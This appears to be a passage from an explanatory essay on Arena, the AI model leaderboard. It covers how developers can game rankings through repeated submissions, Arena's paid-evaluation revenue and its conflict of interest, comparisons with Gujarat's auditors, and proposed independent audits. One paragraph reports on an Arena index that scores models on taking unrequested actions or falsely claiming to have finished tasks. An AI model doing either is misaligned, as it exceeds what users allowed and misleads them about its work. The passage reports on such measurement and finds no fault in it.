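A developer might also submit a wrong ranking on purpose. Suppose it has a slightly better closed model and an open-weight model that could lead the open-weight ranking. If it honestly places the closed model first, an unlucky score for that model would drag down the open-weight model. It can avoid this by placing the open-weight model first. Hays and colleagues propose making the correction separately within each ranking, so that the closed model can't affect a list it isn't on, but two models may then appear in a different order on different lists.

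The most serious practical problem is that developers enter models one at a time. A developer could enter a copy, wait for its score, then enter another and rank it above the first, stopping when one scores high by chance. With 3,000 votes each, about one copy in six scores at least 6 points too high, so this would take about six attempts on average. Arena can't forbid developers from ranking new models above old ones, because new models are usually better. It would need to limit how often a developer can enter similar models, or keep collecting votes until chance has little effect on the scores.

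### Arena's own customers

All these rules depend on Arena to enforce them, and some of the companies it ranks are also its customers. In September 2025 it launched AI Evaluations, which sells detailed analysis based on users' votes to AI developers and other businesses. Arena's annualised revenue, the amount it would earn in a year at the current rate, rose from $30 million in January 2026 to $100 million by June. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) attributes this revenue to the paid evaluations.

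In October 2026 Arena raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures led the round.

Arena's customers pay by the number of battles, votes and prompts they use, according to the investment research company Sacra. Arena therefore earns more when developers test more, which gives it a financial reason to oppose strict limits on testing, at least if the limits covered paid evaluations. If the limits covered only free private tests, developers with enough money could buy similar information.

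Arena argues that it is neutral. When LMArena relaunched its site in 2025, it promised to always be neutral and open. In its October 2026 funding announcement, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 quotes in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), Arena said that the world needs a neutral third party to check whether AI is safe in real use and behaves as people expect, and that it has begun to fill this role. In its earlier reply to Singh and colleagues, Arena denied favouring large developers.

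Arena also differs from Gujarat's auditors in ways that support its case. Members of the public cast the votes that determine an arena score, and the program that turns votes into scores is open source, whereas an auditor in Gujarat could write down any number. A developer also can't replace the best-known arena as easily as a plant could replace a strict auditor with a lenient one. And Arena's evaluations would lose much of their value if customers stopped trusting its rankings.

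But a valuable reputation doesn't always keep a scorer honest. Under Gujarat's old system, a reputation for leniency brought auditors clients. Duflo and colleagues also cite a study of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Developers also have some choice of scorer, since they can advertise whichever arena ranks them highest.

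Arena says in its policy that "anyone can audit our leaderboard using publicly released data". Outsiders can use this data to check the method but not the current ranking, because Arena releases only a fraction of the votes. They also can't fully check decisions about which votes to filter out, how often to show each model, or how many private tests to accept. A company running a leaderboard could use any of these decisions to favour a customer without changing any votes.

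Newer rankings give Arena more discretion. Alongside its October funding, it released an index of how well models' behaviour matches what people want. IT之家 reports that the index covers whether a model takes actions nobody asked for, attributes statements to the wrong source, or falsely says it has finished a task. Several OpenAI models ranked near the top of the first version, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth. Arena has to decide what counts as each failure and how much weight to give it, so its independence matters more here than in a simple count of votes.

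### Checking the scorer

No published study appears to have tested whether Arena's customers receive better scores. If Arena disclosed who its customers were and when they signed up, a researcher could use the launch of AI Evaluations in September 2025 to run such a test. The researcher could compare developers that became customers with those that didn't, before and after the customers started paying, and look at their scores, their share of battles and how many private tests Arena accepted. Large developers are probably more likely to buy evaluations and to improve quickly, so a rise in customers' scores alone wouldn't be evidence of favouritism.

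Independent checks like those in Gujarat would be more convincing. An outside group could collect its own votes on a random selection of models, using similar prompts and voters, and compare its scores with Arena's. It might check 20 models from paying developers and 20 from others, with 3,000 of its own votes and 3,000 Arena votes for each model. If the two sets of votes measured exactly the same thing, the group would have an 80% chance of detecting an average advantage of 7 points for paying developers' models. If innocent differences between the two sets had a standard deviation of 15 points, the advantage would have to be about 14 points for the same chance of detection.

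Arena could also copy Gujarat's new payment system. Developers could pay a fixed annual fee into a fund run by an independent board. The board would use the fund to pay for the public ranking, and would assign private tests by lottery when there weren't enough places. Arena's income from the ranking would then not depend on how much any one developer tested. But developers that now pay nothing would have little reason to join, and Arena would still have a conflict of interest if it kept selling evaluations to developers separately.
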